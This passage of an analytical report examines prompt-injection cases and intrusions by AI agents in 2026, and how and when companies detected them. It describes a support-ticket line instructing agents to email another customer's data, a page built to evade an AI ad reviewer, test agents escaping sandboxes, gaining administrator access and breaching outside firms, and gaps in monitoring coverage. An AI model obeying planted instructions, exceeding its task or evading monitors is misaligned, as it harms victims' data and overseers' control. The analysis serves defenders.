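Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, using public web pages and signals from Defender, its security product. The companies were trying to win customers rather than steal confidential files. The figures don't measure how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the recommendation, and Microsoft says the effectiveness of the attempts varied.

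Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, covers injections on live websites that appeared in data sent back by the company's products. One was the first case the company had observed of a page designed to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. According to SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild*, the attackers' aims ranged from blocking scrapers and forcing purchases to destroying data and taking over accounts.

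SoftwareSeni reports that about 76% of the pages with injections had no other content. An agent would have little reason to visit such a page unless it followed a link or another instruction there, so the number of pages is a poor guide to how many agents were exposed. Some of the pages may also be tests.

As described earlier, Barracuda reported phishing emails aimed at AI assistants. These are more like the attack on the office worker. They show that attackers have begun to write such messages, but again we can't tell from them how often an assistant follows the instructions in one.

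Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Barracuda all sell protection against these attacks, so they gain from making the threat look large. This is no reason to doubt that the pages and emails exist, but it makes it important to know how much traffic each company examined, because 50 prompts could be a large share of it or a tiny one. Google's incentives are more mixed, since it sells security products but also wants people to trust its AI assistant.

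### Eleven cases and how they came to light

The table first lists attacks and demonstrations that used prompt injection. The other seven cases are intrusions by AI agents that did not use it, and they are useful only as evidence of how companies notice unusual machine activity.

| Case | What happened | Injection? | Who noticed, and from what | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement review, reported March 2026 | A web page carried text designed to evade an AI reviewer | Yes, in live use | Unit 42, from its telemetry | Unknown |
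| "Summarize with AI" buttons, reported February 2026 | Companies tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memory | Yes, in live use | Microsoft, from web pages and Defender signals | Unknown |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers made Copilot leak data | Yes, demonstration | The researchers | Does not apply |
| ServiceNow agents, late 2025 | A researcher's support ticket turned agents against other customers' data | Yes, demonstration | The researcher | Does not apply |
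| OpenAI's software repository, July 2026 | Agents under test gained administrator access | No | OpenAI, after an outage | Unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke in | No | Hugging Face, with help from its own AI; OpenAI, from system logs | About 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| OpenAI employee's account, July 2026 | Researchers got in with help from Claude | No | The researchers, who reported it | Days |
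| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Attackers used stolen credentials to enter customers' accounts | No | Huntress and Microsoft, from sign-in and administrator records | Unknown |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | A researcher's agent copied customer records | No | An employee, from unusual query volume | 5 days |
| Chainstack, October 2026 | An attacker's agent reached customer data | No | Chainstack | 5 days |
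| Indian organisations, reported October 2026 | AI developers' agents read business records | No | The AI developers, in internal reviews | Unknown |

None of the four injection cases was discovered because a company's monitoring caught its own agent obeying an attacker, so evidence on how quickly companies notice incidents must come from the other seven cases.

### Five days at WorkOS and Chainstack

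The agents at WorkOS and Chainstack both ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a company's security. An operator sets a goal, and the program's AI agents plan and carry out the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), ARTEX's author published the program on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks.

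WorkOS makes software for developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) gives the timeline from the company's security bulletin. An agent first got into an internal sales tool on 25 October, using a predictable credential that WorkOS had meant only for local development. On 30 October it copied records in bulk. An employee noticed an unusually high number of queries to the customer database that day, after the copying had ended.

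The delay therefore lasted five days mostly because the agent took that long to do something conspicuous. Nothing alerted WorkOS to the earlier access, and Help Net Security reports that the company's monitoring did not flag the activity.

After WorkOS disclosed the breach, a security researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped from a test. The researcher supplied timestamps and details of the requests, which WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched against the company's logs. The logs contained enough information to confirm the account, but nobody had acted on them during the first five days.

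An attacker entered a development system at Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain companies, on 26 October and reached production systems on 29 October. Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off access on 31 October, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). The attacker got in through a test installation of Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data, which was open to the internet with its default administrator password.

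Two days in production is quick by the standards of many break-ins, but some attackers move faster. Help Net Security reports that in one case an agent went from searching public code for passwords to stealing data in five minutes. In another, attackers got from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case involving Barracuda in which an intruder compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before being detected.

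### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* dates the escape to about 9 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found evidence in their system logs on the weekend of 18 July and on 20 July notified Hugging Face, which had already reported the break-in to the FBI.

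HRD's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reports that Hugging Face first detected the intrusion on 16 July. The company knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose it was. Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. This is one of the few cases in which automated analysis helped catch an agent in live use, though the evidence is Hugging Face's own account.

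OpenAI took longer to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face than Hugging Face took to notice it. OpenAI already had reason to look closely, because agents had breached its own systems only days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that these agents left notes for each other in an internal software repository and found a flaw that gave them administrator access. They then overloaded the repository and caused an outage, and the investigation that followed showed that they had compromised the repository.

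IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets OpenAI's 37-page report as evidence of a slow response as well as a weak test environment. The logs existed, but nobody acted on them until after an outage in the first case and after the damage in the second.

A monitor also can't flag runs that never reach it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic went unmonitored. Outside testers later estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, probably went unmonitored between May and July. The two figures cover different periods and may define the traffic differently, so they may not be directly comparable. Even so, a company that multiplies its monitor's detection rate by assumed coverage could overestimate its protection.

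### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued advisory CIAD-2026-0049 on AI agents as attackers. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that several AI developers had told the agency about tests in which their agents went beyond the task and reached live systems of Indian organisations. The agents found passwords and connection settings in public code and badly configured cloud services, and used them to read business records, including personal data.

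According to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*, none of the organisations had detected the access. Each case came to light only because the AI developer reviewed its own records and reported what it found.

The advisory from CERT-In, which has no security product to sell, shows that agents can read confidential records at several organisations without anyone there noticing. The detection rate of zero in these cases doesn't show that Indian companies never detect such intrusions, because the agency learned of the cases through the developers' disclosures. An organisation that had noticed and blocked an agent early might have treated it as ordinary scanning, with no breach to report.

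These cases are unusual because the developers had their own logs of the access. Without those logs, no one could have checked whether the victims' silence meant that nothing had happened. Discussing a July review by Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler raises the same problem: the record needed to explain an incident may belong to the company that caused it, and that company may have no reason to look. The firm adds that logs no one queries are only a record of the past.

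CERT-In advises organisations to monitor for attacks and keep their logs for at least 180 days. Keeping logs longer would help an organisation that receives a late warning from a developer, but the organisation would still have needed that warning.

### What gave the intruders away

Several of the intruders were conspicuous. OpenAI's agents caused an outage, and the agent at WorkOS sent so many queries that an employee noticed. The ConnectWise attackers, whom Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, were even more conspicuous.

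Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the hackers unsuccessfully tried more than 151,000 password guesses against eight organisations. They got in elsewhere with stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's own cloud apps. With these, they made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, working through a sorted list of customers.

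On 15 October, the security company Huntress saw one of the apps give itself the highest administrator role, which Microsoft's Defender has a specific alert for. By the next day, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations. Ordinary sign-in and administrator records were enough to find the attack, without anyone reading a model's reasoning or judging its intentions. But some of the attacks had reached privileged access in less than three hours.

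The theft from the email assistant would leave far fewer signs. While the worker is using her account, the assistant uses it to open one file and send one message. It makes no failed sign-ins and changes no administrator roles, and a limit on bulk copying would not affect it. The alarms that worked in these cases would probably miss it, so catching intruders who leave many signs is weak evidence that monitoring catches injections.

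Decoys depend less on volume because nearly any contact with one is suspicious. A decoy is a fake file, account or service that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents mistook Amazon's decoy services for real AI services and sent them requests containing the agents' own records of their campaigns.

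A company could put a decoy file among its confidential documents and raise an alarm whenever an assistant opens it. That would help against an injection that tells the assistant to collect everything confidential, but not against one that asks for a particular file. A wide search for a legitimate request might also set off the alarm.

### The attacks that never become public

An attack becomes a public case only if somebody notices it and somebody then publishes it. If N attacks succeed, people notice a share d of them, and a share r of those become public, then

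public cases = N × d × r.

Twenty public cases could mean that 100 attacks succeeded and a fifth became known, or that 10,000 succeeded and one in 500 did. The number of public cases alone isn't enough to tell which is right. It also isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, because the list includes only cases that somebody detected.

The delays have a similar bias. If an agent entered a company's systems in October and the company still hasn't noticed, the case is missing from November's reports, so the average delay in published cases is too short. ARTEX had been public for about three and a half months when the WorkOS and Chainstack cases appeared, so no ARTEX case known by then could have had a longer delay.

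Prompt injections may be especially likely to go uncounted. A company that discovers a confidential file has leaked may blame the worker, a stolen password or a mistake by the model. To recognise an injection, it needs a record of the text the model read, which OpenTelemetry doesn't capture by default. Data-protection law can force a company to disclose the loss of personal data, but the leaked file may not contain any.

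Researchers' demonstrations, by contrast, nearly always become public, because researchers do them to publish the results. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes one by Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that looks for security risks in business software. Costello added a line to a ServiceNow support ticket instructing any AI agent that read it to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. To do this, the agent that read the ticket enlisted other agents that had access to customer records and email.

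ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and warned customers about the risks of communication between agents, but left the feature on by default. AdExchanger does not report an attacker using the method. Microsoft said EchoLeak affected no customers. Demonstrations like these can show that an attack worked on a real product, often with several defences in place, but can't show how often criminals use it.

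Researchers also tend to choose well-known targets, because a flaw in Copilot or ChatGPT brings more attention than one in an assistant a company built for its own staff. The smaller system may have weaker protection and no outside testers. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* describes researchers who stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, and told the companies involved. A criminal with the same access would have had strong reason not to disclose it.

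The ARTEX cases overrepresent clumsy attackers in the same way. Help Net Security reports that current tools of this kind favour speed over stealth and leave traces that help defenders. Google's threat researchers expect stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of their autumn report. If they are right, companies could notice a smaller share of attacks while the number of attacks rises, so the count of public cases might hardly change.
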